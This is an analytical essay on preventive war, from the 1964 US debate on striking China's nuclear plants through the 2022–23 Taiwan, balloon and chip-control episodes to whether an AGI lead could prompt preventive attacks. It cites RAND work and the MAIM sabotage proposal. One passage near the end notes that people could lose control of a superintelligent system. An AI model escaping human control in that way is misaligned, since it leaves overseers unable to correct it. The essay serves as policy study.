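In late August, satellite photographs showed that a test site at Lop Nur, in western China, could be ready within two months. CIA analysts still expected no test before the end of the year, because they thought China had too little plutonium.

On 15 September Rusk, McCone, McGeorge Bundy and the secretary of defense, Robert McNamara, agreed that it would be better to let China test its bomb than to take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open the possibility of attacking the plants if the United States was already fighting China for some other reason, or of joining the Soviet Union in a warning or even a preventive attack. The president approved these recommendations the same day.

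Two days later Henry Rowen, a Pentagon official, gave a group of government planners the best argument for an attack. He granted that a Chinese bomb would change little in the next few years, but asked them to look 15 years ahead. In the 15 years since the first Soviet test, the growth of Soviet power had transformed American strategy and defence budgets. In another 15 years China might have crude intercontinental missiles, and the United States might have to spend $30 billion on missile defences. Rowen thought that a limited conventional raid could destroy the two main plants and delay the programme by two to five years.

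Robert Johnson replied that China was well behind where the Soviet Union had been in 1949 and that the United States would keep its great superiority. An attack would not stop other countries from building bombs, since some, such as Israel, had reasons of their own. It would also only delay China's programme, and repeating it two or three times would be very difficult. Rostow added that the Soviet Union had become more cautious after it acquired nuclear weapons. Others objected that Rowen had compared the best case for an attack with the worst case for waiting, and Rowen cheerfully conceded the point, according to Komer's record of the discussion.

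On 25 September McGeorge Bundy had lunch with Dobrynin and again offered to discuss the Chinese programme. Dobrynin implied that Moscow already took a Chinese bomb for granted. He said the bomb would have only a psychological effect in Asia, and gently mentioned that the Soviet Union and China were still allied by treaty.

China exploded its first nuclear device at Lop Nur on 16 October 1964. Within days, radioactive debris showed that the device contained uranium, which surprised American officials. President Johnson issued a calm statement reaffirming American commitments in Asia. In Taiwan, Chiang Kai-shek demanded an attack on China's nuclear plants before China could deliver the weapon, but Washington offered only reassurance. A presidential committee on the spread of nuclear weapons considered the use of force that winter and did not recommend it. Burr and Richelson's document collection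 *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (2001) notes that the committee's chairman was interested in the idea but other members opposed it.

### Why the motive did not lead to an attack

Robert Johnson's finding about the balance of power probably mattered most, because it weakened the motive itself. Most officials came to think that the expected loss of power was too small to meet Powell's condition for war. Rowen disagreed with them largely about the time horizon. But a shift spread over 15 years also gave the United States 15 years to build up its own forces and reassure its allies, whereas the harm to American interests from an attack would come at once. The president's decision was consistent with Johnson's reasoning, but nobody can show that he accepted it or even read the summary.

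Officials also doubted that the effects of an attack would last. Johnson expected China to rebuild its plants, probably underground and behind stronger air defences, which would make a second attack harder. The United States would have taken the blame for starting a conflict and would soon have faced the same problem. The errors about Baotou and Lanzhou suggest that officials' doubts about the intelligence were, if anything, too mild.

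The risk of a wider war mattered a great deal to President Johnson. China might have retaliated against Taiwan or American bases in East Asia, and Beijing or Moscow might have mistaken deep bombing raids for the start of a general attack. Gady writes that Chinese manpower worried Johnson more than possible nuclear retaliation. China had no bomb in September 1964, but the prospect of a conventional war was still enough to deter the United States, the stronger side. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how leaders would behave with a stronger motive and a nuclear-armed rival.

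Soviet help might have reduced that risk and made an attack easier to justify abroad. Burr and Richelson think Dobrynin's refusal effectively settled the argument. President Johnson had already ruled out an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, so the refusal removed the only option left in peacetime. It was not a great surprise, since Robert Johnson had said in April that Soviet consent was very unlikely.

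Finally, the president faced an election in November and was campaigning as the candidate of peace against Barry Goldwater, a hawkish Republican. In early October the administration cancelled a U-2 flight over Lop Nur, mainly because of the risk of an incident before the election, according to a CIA telegram. A president unwilling to risk losing a spy plane was very unlikely to bomb two nuclear plants. But the election cannot be the whole explanation, because he continued to avoid war with China after he won, even as he escalated the war in Vietnam in 1965.

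Officials continued to consider preventive attacks after the president had decided against them. On 2 November 1964 McNamara told the Joint Chiefs that China's nuclear capability was a greater long-term threat than North Vietnam, and that China's nuclear plants would be worth attacking if the United States began heavy bombing of the North. In the spring of 1965 Navy officials proposed sinking China's first missile submarine on its maiden voyage. They expected such a submarine within a few years, but China did not test-launch a missile from one until the early 1980s.

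### The Soviet soundings of 1969

In August 1969, five years after Dobrynin had played down the Chinese bomb, his government sounded out the idea of striking China's nuclear facilities. Soviet and Chinese forces were then fighting on their border. Burr and Richelson describe this as a threat and leave open whether Soviet leaders meant it. It may have been meant to pressure Beijing over the border, in which case it would be poor evidence of a preventive motive.

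By then the United States was no longer looking for a partner in such an attack. President Richard Nixon thought China's nuclear potential made a new relationship with Beijing necessary, although the journalist Patrick Tyler has argued that Nixon seriously considered tacitly supporting a Soviet strike, which never took place.

Nixon learned that Soviet leaders were far more worried about a nuclear China than he was. Helmut Sonnenfeldt, a State Department analyst, had given a possible reason in an October 1963 paper that Burr published. He argued that a modest Chinese nuclear force might suit the United States because it could threaten the Soviet Union but not reach American territory.

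## Taiwan, the balloon and the chip controls, 2022–23

China was clearly the weaker side in the confrontations of 1995 to 2001, so they do not show how a near peer would behave. By 2022 it had the world's largest navy by number of ships, and its missiles had been able to hit American cities for about four decades. US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taipei in August 2022 and the flight of a Chinese balloon across the United States in early 2023 therefore provide some evidence of how a near peer behaves in a crisis.

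China still feared attack despite its new strength. The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss*, a paper on crisis management, reports that Chinese leaders feared a direct American attack shortly before the 2020 US presidential election. This fear might have led to pre-emption, but China did not act on it.

### Pelosi in Taipei

China tried to stop Pelosi from visiting Taiwan. *Tracking the Fourth Taiwan Strait Crisis* (2022), a day-by-day record by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes drones over one of Taiwan's outlying islands on 28 July and a high alert at the Chinese command responsible for Taiwan. Pelosi's aircraft avoided the South China Sea, where China was holding drills, and reached Taipei from the east on 2 August.

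Soon after Pelosi landed, China announced live-fire exercises in six zones around Taiwan, some within 10 nautical miles of the coast, and Taiwan later reported a seventh. She left on 3 August, and the next day China fired 11 ballistic missiles according to China and Taiwan, or nine according to Japan. Japan reported that five had landed in its exclusive economic zone and estimated that at least four had flown over Taiwan, which no Chinese missile had done before. In the week from 2 August, an average of nearly 26 Chinese military aircraft a day entered the zone in which Taiwan monitors approaching aircraft, compared with about three a day earlier that year. Many crossed the median line, an informal boundary down the middle of the strait. But up to 8 August, Chinese military aircraft and warships had stayed out of the airspace and territorial waters of Taiwan's main island.

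On 5 August Beijing announced eight further measures, listed in *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022). It cancelled talks between senior commanders, talks on defence policy and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended talks on climate change and cooperation on illegal migration, drugs and crime.

The American response was milder than in 1996, when President Clinton sent two carrier groups. President Biden's defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, told a carrier group already in the region to stay longer. The administration also postponed an intercontinental missile test to reduce the risk of miscalculation, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2022). Two American cruisers sailed through the strait on 28 August.

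Observers disagreed about what China was rehearsing. *Taiwan* (2022), a chapter of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's report to Congress, describes drills that could help China prepare for a blockade or an invasion. In CSIS's *The Military Dimensions of the Fourth Taiwan Strait Crisis*, a panel discussion held that August, Christopher Twomey of the Naval Postgraduate School said he thought the exercises were mainly a political signal. He pointed out that a real blockade would involve stopping and searching ships, and that nobody had reported any searches. Roderick Lee, who studies the Chinese air force, added that the air force's annual summer exercises provide better training.

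### An old grievance with stronger forces

Beijing's stated complaint was about Taiwan's status. Its spokesperson, Hua Chunying, said the visit concerned "China's sovereignty and territorial integrity", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Hua Chunying’s Regular Press Conference on August 3, 2022* (2022). She accused Washington of hollowing out the one-China principle. The Chinese embassy demanded that the United States "rectify its mistakes", according to The Day's *White House, China snap at each other in wake of Pelosi visit*. Fravel, also in the CSIS discussion, thought these concerns were genuine. He noted that Chinese officials had been talking about a "fake" one-China policy since the previous October.

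Hua's list of grievances did include one about military power, American arms sales to Taiwan. But China did not make ending those sales a condition for stopping the exercises. It declared the exercises complete on 10 August, although Washington had conceded nothing.

Washington had little to offer, because the visit had already happened and Beijing did not trust restatements of American policy. The White House spokesman John Kirby still said that nothing had changed. As in 1995, the assurance came from an administration that did not control Congress. But China was now strong enough to do without a concession. It changed the status quo around Taiwan on its own by sending aircraft across the median line until the crossings became routine.

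No internal Chinese record of the decision is public. Taiwanese officials told the journalist Kathrin Hille that they thought China had been planning its response since April, when news of a possible visit first came out. If so, the timing depended on Pelosi's travel plans rather than on a forecast of the military balance. Hua publicly claimed that time was on China's side, since the visit would only speed up unification, but a spokesperson would probably say so regardless of what the leadership believed.

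The best evidence for a preventive motive is Lee's judgment that Chinese officials probably saw the visit as the culmination of American efforts to contain China through Taiwan, since containment is a matter of power. But a government that wanted to fight before containment tightened would hardly have published its exercise zones in advance and stopped after a week. Fravel's reading, that Beijing saw an unfavourable political trend and wanted to show its resolve, fits better and is close to the closing window of 1995–96.

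Nothing suggests that the United States wanted to fight while the odds were good. The Quincy Institute's *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis*, a manual for officials current to August 2026, describes the stakes over Taiwan as sovereignty for China and the credibility of alliances for the United States. Scholars described the stakes in the 1996 Taiwan Strait crisis in much the same way.

### The balloon

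The balloon entered American airspace over Alaska on 28 January 2023. By 1 February people could see it from the ground in Montana, where the United States bases some of its nuclear missiles. Washington said it was for surveillance. Beijing expressed regret and said it was a civilian weather airship that the wind had blown off course. On 3 February the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, postponed a trip to Beijing hours before he was due to leave, and the next day an American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina. Austin asked for a call with China's defence minister, Wei Fenghe. Beijing refused and later said that the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for one.

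The balloon incident reversed the roles of the EP-3 dispute. China now had to explain an intrusion, and the United States was defending its airspace in front of an angry public. The balloon carried no crew to be released in return for a letter, as the EP-3's had been, so the dispute faded. Blinken met China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, in Munich two weeks later and went to Beijing in June. High-level military talks did not resume until after Biden met Xi Jinping in California in November.

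The balloon incident was at most a near crisis by Swaine's definition, since neither government seems to have considered fighting over it. Biden let the balloon drift across the country for several days because falling debris might have hurt people. Washington wanted China to admit the intrusion and not repeat it, neither of which would have weakened China's forces. China's expression of regret might have been enough if the balloon had been less visible.

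One American measure did aim at Chinese capabilities. On 10 February the Commerce Department restricted exports to six Chinese organisations that it linked to military balloons and airships. The step was minor, but it relied on export controls, which Washington had already used against China's chip industry.

Beijing's refusal to take the call was probably more dangerous than the balloon. Austin did not have a substantive conversation with a Chinese defence minister between November 2022 and April 2024, while the two countries' forces continued to operate close together. Beijing was treating communication as a favour it could withdraw. This raised the risk of accidental war, which exists whether or not either side has a preventive motive.

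### Is China running out of time?

The American political scientists Hal Brands and Michael Beckley think China will be most dangerous when its leaders realise that its rise is ending. In *China Is a Declining Power*, Brands and Beckley (2021) describe a "peaking power trap", in which a country's relative power is at its height and about to fade. They contrast this with the better-known "Thucydides trap", the idea that war becomes likely when a rising power threatens to displace an established one. Their book *Danger Zone* came out in August 2022, and China's response to Pelosi's visit did not surprise Beckley, according to Tufts Now (2022).

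If the book is right, the exercises of 2022 may have been an early sign that China was in a hurry. It treats Taiwan as the place where early aggression might most improve China's prospects. Chinese leaders who believed this would think they had limited time to act. They would also have a preventive motive if they expected China to lose ground militarily to the United States.

Beckley's scholarly work relies more on economics. In *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), he argues that peaking powers have been the most dangerous kind of country over the past 150 years. Rapid growth gives them the means to disrupt the international order, and a long slowdown then drives them to expand abroad to revive growth. *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures* says that China's leaders have ruled out economic reform as too risky and are tightening control at home while carving out privileged economic zones abroad.

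A government that expands in search of markets has a different motive from one that fights because it fears being weaker in a later war. Beckley could therefore be right about the danger without having identified a preventive motive.

Substantial economic and demographic evidence supports the "Peak China" argument. Brands and Beckley expect China to lose about 70 million working-age adults and gain 130 million older people between 2020 and 2035. China Leadership Monitor's *Organizing American Policy Around “Peak China” is a Bad Bet* quotes these figures and accepts that the population is ageing and shrinking, but rejects the policy conclusion. The argument still has supporters, including Small Wars Journal (2026), which presents it as a serious challenge to the older view that China's rise is irreversible.

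Critics dispute several steps in the argument. Responsible Statecraft (2022) welcomed the attention to China's slowdown but questioned the book's comparison with the years before 1914 and 1941. German commanders before 1914 said in private that time was against them, but no Chinese document recording similar statements has come to light. Asia Society's *The Delusion of Peak China* questions whether a country's power is waning if its economy underperforms while its armed forces modernise and its diplomacy gains influence. A preventive motive depends on the military trend, which has been moving in China's favour. Even *Peak China* (Agee, 2025), a chapter on the risks of a peaking China, says that China has clearly risen and cites its rapid military modernisation.

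Brands and Beckley's prediction also depends on what Chinese leaders believe, and in public they sound confident. A later article in the China Leadership Monitor quotes the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, as writing that China's hard power and capacity for innovation keep growing. The article also says that the United States had to retreat from its 2025 trade war because China could cut off supplies of rare earths and magnets. Chen was writing in a party newspaper, where an official could hardly say that China was declining. Asia Society's *How Does Beijing Read U.S. Power* assumes only that the idea of a rising East and a declining West probably persuades some policymakers in Beijing.

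The same study expects a China convinced of its rise to respond aggressively to new American efforts to curb its influence. But such a China would also have good reason to put off a war over Taiwan, which is why The Nightly's *US-China power struggle* calls Chinese hubris perhaps the best guarantor of peace. The columnist suspects that Chinese power is in fact peaking, in which case Beijing may wait too long. If its leaders discover the decline late, the motive that Brands and Beckley describe could appear suddenly.

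China has not attacked Taiwan in the four years since Pelosi's visit, but this is only weak evidence against the peaking argument, which covers a whole decade. For now, the argument is more useful as a warning about what Chinese leaders might do if they lost confidence than as an explanation of what they did in 2022.

### "As large of a lead as possible"

Fear of China's future power did shape US policy in 2022, but outside the confrontations over Taiwan and the balloon. On 16 September, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, but that this was no longer enough. In fields such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, it now had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible".

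The Commerce Department issued the chip controls on 7 October 2022. They required a licence to sell China chips that exceeded limits on both processing power and the speed at which chips exchange data. Nvidia's A100, then widely used to train large AI models, exceeded both limits. The rules also covered the equipment for making advanced chips and barred Americans without a licence from helping Chinese factories make them. Nvidia responded with the A800, a version that exchanged data more slowly, and a year later the department rewrote the limits to cover it. Japan and the Netherlands, which make essential chipmaking machines, introduced their own controls in 2023.

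By the tests used for the earlier crises, this policy looks preventive. It targeted a source of China's future strength, and Beijing could not have ended it with an apology or a statement. A Chinese promise to use the chips only for civilian purposes would have been hard to verify and easy to break. Sullivan's argument also implied that waiting would make things worse. Public speeches are normally weak evidence of motive, but the rules that followed this one cost American companies sales, so the administration probably meant what he said. Officials also cited present dangers, including the use of advanced chips in weapons design and surveillance, so the desire for a lasting lead was not their only reason.

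Like the air raids that Robert Johnson studied in 1964, the chip controls aimed at delay, but they relied on licences rather than a preventive attack on China.

Under Powell's condition, such a policy can substitute for war. In the earlier example, the declining state has a 0.6 chance of winning now, each side's costs are 0.1 and the weight on the future is 0.9. Fighting now is worth 0.5. If the state expects its chance of winning to fall to 0.3, the best peace is worth 0.46, so it fights. If export controls slow its rival enough to keep the later chance at 0.4, peace is worth 0.55, and the state has no reason to fight. The figures are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out how the rival reacts.

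Economic restrictions can provoke war, as when Japan attacked the United States in 1941 after an American oil embargo threatened to immobilise its navy. The chip controls were less drastic because they slowed China's progress without taking away forces it already had. A country that is still rising, even if more slowly than it had hoped, has reason to wait.

### Beijing's answer

Beijing understood the controls as an attack on its future power. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said the United States was abusing export controls to preserve its technological hegemony. In March 2023 Xi accused Western countries, led by the United States, of "containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. These complaints concerned relative power much more directly than China's demands over Pelosi's visit or the balloon had.

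China responded to the US chip controls with economic measures. It filed a complaint at the World Trade Organization in December 2022. In 2023 it restricted purchases from the American memory-chip maker Micron and began requiring licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking. It held no missile tests and made no military threat over the controls, and Xi met Biden in Bali five weeks after Washington announced them.

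American policy has since become less consistent. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the rules, then allowed them again in July. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule that let officials consider such sales case by case, while Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits. By then Beijing was discouraging its companies from buying American chips, so it was unclear how many H200s would reach China.

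Supporters of these sales argued that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. But a government that seriously feared lasting subordination to a rival would be unlikely to sell that rival powerful AI chips for a share of the revenue. The preventive aim behind the 2022 chip controls had apparently weakened, or at least was now being weighed against commercial interests.

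The preventive motive was thus separate from the crises. In the crises, each side used or displayed military force over sovereignty and standing, and neither demanded limits on the other's future strength. The chip controls did aim to limit China's future strength, but the two governments fought over them with licences and trade complaints. The Quincy Institute manual *Preventing and Managing a US-China Crisis* assumes that neither side is deliberately seeking military conflict, which seems to have been true in 2022 and 2023.

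When China punished Taiwan's exporters in August 2022, it blocked imports of citrus fruit and fish but not chips, even though the island makes most of the world's most advanced chips and is therefore the obvious place for the two tracks to meet.

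## Why an AGI lead could create a preventive motive

The chip controls aimed to slow China's progress over several years, which gave Beijing time to respond with licences and trade complaints. An AGI lead might give a rival only months to respond. Suppose Chinese intelligence has credible evidence that an American company is six months from AGI, while China's own developers are a year away. (The roles could also be reversed.) An apology or a release of prisoners would not ease Beijing's fear of what the United States could do to China a few years later.

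Evidence of an American lead in AGI would give Chinese leaders a preventive motive only if they also believed that AGI would speed up AI research, that the lead would then grow, that it would have a military use against which their nuclear weapons gave no protection, and that they could never recover. AGI need only match human ability, and a rival with many capable digital workers would be richer but not necessarily able to dictate terms.

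### From a six-month lead to lasting subordination

An AI system that can do an AI researcher's job can help build its own successor, and its owner can run many copies at once. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this could become self-reinforcing. Better AI would improve AI software, chip design and chip manufacturing, which would in turn produce better AI. The extreme version, which researchers call an intelligence explosion, would end in superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

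Many AI researchers take this possibility seriously. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts, more than half of whom saw at least an even chance that technological progress would accelerate dramatically once AI outperformed people at most tasks. They thought it might be more than ten times as fast within five years. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything.

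Faster research could turn a small lead into a large one. If AGI made research ten times as fast, the American company would make five years' worth of ordinary progress in the six months before Chinese developers reached AGI. China would still be six months behind on the calendar, but the gap in capability would be ten times as wide. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis from IAPS, a Washington AI policy institute, argues that a rival should care about the size of the gap, not whether the leader has crossed some threshold. However, some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think espionage would soon erase the lead, since a stolen AI system could save a rival years of work.

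A nuclear power with even a very large economic lead would still need a way round a nuclear rival's deterrent before it could dictate to that rival. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a series of essays in 2024 that superintelligence could provide one. He and others worry that AI might locate an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make possible a missile defence that stops every missile. Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND has made a more cautious version of this argument. According to The Washington Times (2025), he told a Senate committee in March 2025 that AGI might bring a significant first-mover advantage through the sudden emergence of a "decisive wonder weapon".

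If all this happened, the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage, a term that the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The leader could presumably stop rivals from catching up, so a rival might expect its subordination to last. But a monopoly on a powerful weapon does not guarantee lasting dominance. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and it did not prevent the Soviet Union from building a bomb. The fear of lasting subordination therefore depends on the leader being willing to use its advantage to suppress the rival, or on the gap continuing to widen even if the leader does not.

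Some American writing could encourage this fear. Aschenbrenner recommended that the United States build a healthy lead and then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues object that he seemed to assume China would not start a preventive war first. He also seemed to assume that Washington could then either intimidate Beijing into accepting the regime or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government with acceptable losses. An official in Beijing who read Aschenbrenner's essays might well conclude that China should act before the United States could do either.

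Washington could promise not to exploit its lead, but the promise would face Fearon's commitment problem. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might remedy this by helping states monitor agreements and make binding commitments. However, this help would probably come only with the AGI itself, after the weaker side had to decide whether to fight.

### How likely is a preventive attack?

The most systematic study of the question comes from RAND. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure the benefits of AGI for themselves or to deny them to a rival. They take the technology as given and examine the politics. A later edition sets out four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes in his newsletter on AI research:

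1. The expected shift in the balance of power. The pressure to attack is greatest when leaders expect the shift to be large and fast and the first mover's advantage to last.
2. How well preventive action would work. An attack on a programme that can recover in a few months buys little time.
3. What preventive action would cost. The attacker has to consider retaliation and the danger of a general war.
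4. Whether leaders think conflict is inevitable. The study includes here the expectation that a stronger rival would make excessive coercive demands, even without a war.

The RAND study's variables overlap with Levy's conditions for a strong preventive motive, but the study separates an attack's effectiveness from the harm the attacker could suffer as a result. This distinction is useful because a small covert operation might bring the attacker little harm but achieve almost nothing, whereas an attack large enough to end a programme might start a nuclear war.

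How quickly AGI spreads through a country's economy and armed forces affects the first variable. Clark, who co-founded the AI company Anthropic, concludes that slow diffusion would reduce the danger because a state that was behind would feel it had time to catch up. The danger would be much greater if AI improved itself and changed the military balance within months. The study's later edition proposes making attacks less effective by building dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres.

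Burdette and Demelash analyse three scenarios in which preventive pressures could lead to war and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

This second finding reverses the usual picture, in which China attacks to stop the United States from reaching AGI. There are plausible reasons for the finding. A state that attacks to prevent a monopoly has to risk war over a technology that does not yet exist, against a rival that is at least its equal. A state that already has AGI knows what the technology can do and may have gained a military advantage from it, so it would probably lose less by fighting. It also has an actual lead to lose. In the scenario above, the United States would reach AGI with China only six months behind. China would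 then be the rising state, and the United States would have to decide whether to let it catch up.

When American officials faced a similar decision in 1964, most of them thought a Chinese bomb would change little. A government that owed its supremacy to AGI might worry much more about losing that supremacy.

The later edition, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusions. The working paper's abstract describes "preventive war" as more likely in an attempt to preserve a monopoly, but the later edition's abstract refers to "preventive attacks" instead. An attack need not lead to war, as Israel's 1981 strike on the Iraqi reactor showed. Both editions give a low probability of war, but this does not mean that sabotage or a limited strike is unlikely.

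Other RAND work is also fairly reassuring about war. In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Burdette and three colleagues examined six ways AI might contribute to a war, including preventive war. According to the article's title, AI probably won't cause one, and RAND told its readers not to worry about it. A different RAND study, whose abstract an Argentine defence institute reposted as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, is less reassuring about the transition to AGI. Drawing on past power shifts and the spread of nuclear weapons, it finds that uncertainty about what AGI will do might make leaders imagine the worst, or might discourage them from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

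### Nuclear costs in the war condition

Powell's condition for war shows why so much depends on nuclear weapons. In the simplified form used for earlier cases, the declining state fights if

p1 − cD > (1 − d) + d(p2 + cR)

Suppose the declining state would win a war now with probability 0.6 but would have no chance once its rival had AGI, so p1 = 0.6 and p2 = 0. This is the largest possible fall from 0.6. The weight on the future, d, is still 0.9. Because both states have nuclear weapons, a war does each of them damage equal to 0.5, or half the value of everything in dispute.

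Fighting now is worth 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 to the declining state. The best peace is worth 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, so it does not fight, even though it would probably win a war now and expects to be certain to lose one later. It could still do enormous damage in a losing war, so the rising state would concede up to half of the stake to avoid one. Greater patience does not change the result, because peace would be worth 0.5 even if the declining state cared only about the future.

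Suppose AGI also let the rising state fight without suffering any damage, so that cR = 0. The best peace is then worth only 0.1, the same as fighting, and a slightly more patient state would choose war. In this example, losing the ability to retaliate matters much more than losing a future war.

Leaders would not know in advance whether their deterrent would fail. If they gave failure a probability of q, the expected cost of a later war to the rising state would be 0.5 × (1 − q), and peace would be worth 0.55 − 0.45q. With the full nuclear cost of 0.5, the value of peace falls to the value of fighting only when q reaches 1, so leaders would have to be certain that their deterrent would fail. They could be much less certain if they thought they could act at a lower cost, for example because the rival would not answer a limited attack with nuclear weapons.

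| Cost to the declining state of acting now (cD) | Value of acting now | Probability of deterrent failure at which it is indifferent (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 100% |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 78% |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 33% |

These figures probably overstate the appeal of a limited attack, because they are based on the same 0.6 chance of winning and on the winner taking the whole stake permanently. Sabotage might fail or only delay the rival. But the table suggests why an attack short of war is the more likely danger. Leaders who thought such an attack could stay limited might attempt it even if they doubted that AGI would ever give their rival a decisive strategic advantage.

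### Fearon on nuclear survivability

Fearon thinks that nuclear deterrents would survive AGI. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues for RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, he argues that AGI could cancel the effects of nuclear weapons only by making possible either a first strike that disarmed the enemy or a nearly perfect defence.

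A disarming strike would have to eliminate submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to succeed, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. AGI might produce better simulations, but Fearon doubts that it could reliably estimate the chance of success. The defender could make the problem harder by using decoys and positioning its forces at random, since even a superintelligent system cannot predict a coin toss without information it lacks. Disabling the defender's communications would probably have only a temporary effect, and a worried state could isolate its nuclear command systems more thoroughly.

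He considers a perfect defence even less likely. A rival could overwhelm the defence with more missiles and decoys, or deliver its weapons by means the defence did not cover. Russia has already responded to American missile defences by developing new ways to avoid them.

Fearon also questions arguments that credit AGI with any power the laws of physics allow. Anyone who argues this way has an answer to every countermeasure, which makes a meaningful discussion of policy impossible. Even racing for AGI would not make sense, because nobody could safely trust their own government with such power. He prefers to ask what AGI could not do, or could do only with difficulty. For instance, it could not make a new weapon effective before people had built factories, trained soldiers and made thousands of small decisions about how to use it.

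A nuclear deterrent can protect a country from a much stronger one. North Korea has about 7 per cent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it fairly secure against invasion, and the United States has not been able to coerce it into giving up its weapons. On this view, AGI could make the United States vastly richer than China without making an invasion of China any safer. Fearon concludes that reaching AGI first would not increase a country's military power sharply enough to justify "present-day panic", an intensive arms race or an attack on a rival's programme.

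Even if the deterrent survives, how much a weaker state could keep depends on how the two sides bargain. In the calculation above, the weaker state kept half of the stake because the rising state conceded everything it would save by not fighting. If the rising state could make a final demand, a rival that was certain to lose a war might surrender everything, and peace would again be worth only 0.1. Fearon's account of nuclear crises gives a reason to expect better terms for the weaker state. He compares conventional conflicts to wrestling matches, which the stronger side tends to win, and nuclear ones to auctions in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome, as a government threatened with overthrow almost certainly would.

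A country's deterrent might work less well in a dispute over something less vital than its independence. Fearon accepts that the first state to use AGI on the battlefield might be able to seize or hold marginal territory, for example if China tried to disable American forces in the western Pacific in the opening stages of an attack on Taiwan. He also says that a one-sided advantage in cyber operations could greatly strengthen a conventional offensive, at least for a while. A country could therefore keep its deterrent and its independence but still expect to be weaker in a war over Taiwan. Fear of that weakness would be preventive by Levy's definition, although much less serious than a fear of lasting subordination.

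### Doubts about the deterrent

Rendall and colleagues are less confident that countermeasures would work. They cite a comparison between a human speculating about superintelligence and a gorilla trying to imagine how people might defeat it. They argue that Fearon discounts superintelligence because nobody can say what it would be like, and that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. Before modern medicine, people would have had trouble conceiving of viruses, but biological warfare turned out to be a real danger.

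This criticism is only partly fair, because some of Fearon's reasons do not depend on a picture of superintelligence. His points about missing information and untested operations would apply to any attacker. But they mainly show that a leading state with AGI could not be confident of disarming its rival, whereas the preventive motive depends on the rival's confidence in its own deterrent. Neither China nor the United States could test whether China's deterrent would still work against a superintelligent opponent, so China might fear being disarmed even if the same uncertainty restrained the United States.

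Other contributors to the collection share this concern. According to the editors' summary, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe about the technology, and that fear of a disarming strike could motivate a preventive attack even if such a strike were impossible. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, warns that a state might feel it had to strike first if it believed a rival was close to neutralising its deterrent.

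Fearon thinks a leader is unlikely to plan a nuclear first strike just because the odds have improved. He is more concerned about pre-emption in a severe crisis, when each side fears that the other will shoot first. An AGI lead could therefore make war more likely in two ways. It could give the weaker side a preventive motive over months or years, and it could make both sides quicker to fire in a crisis that started for some other reason.

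A weaker state could repair its deterrent instead of fighting. Fearon expects states to do this, as they did when technology threatened their nuclear forces in the past, though he acknowledges that the arms race would bring its own dangers. China could probably build and hide enough new weapons to preserve its ability to retaliate if the military effects of AGI took a decade to appear, but it might not be able to if they took only a year.

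Rendall and colleagues do not think preventive war is the likely outcome. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might fail to stop the rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China fighting a nuclear power to stop something that looks harmless. But they think either government might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, rather than let a rival gain a decisive strategic advantage. They consider this especially likely if the rival's AI was visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because of the island's chip industry.

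The same paper also warns that people could lose control of a superintelligent system. This would give a rival government another reason to stop the project, but not a preventive motive in the sense used here, because the government would fear the AI rather than the country that built it. The two fears call for different assurances. Evidence that the Americans could control their system would ease the fear of losing control but might worsen the fear of American power.

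### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of Scale AI) think that a willingness to attack AI projects could help keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they propose a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. According to a summary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), a state that bid aggressively for sole dominance in AI would face preventive sabotage by its rivals. If each state knew this, it would have little reason to make such a bid.

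The name recalls mutual assured destruction, but MAIM is a standing threat of preventive attack, whereas nuclear deterrence is a threat to punish an attack after it happens. Under MAIM, a state threatens to act merely because a rival is about to become too strong. MAIM's supporters hope that nobody will ever have to carry out the threat.

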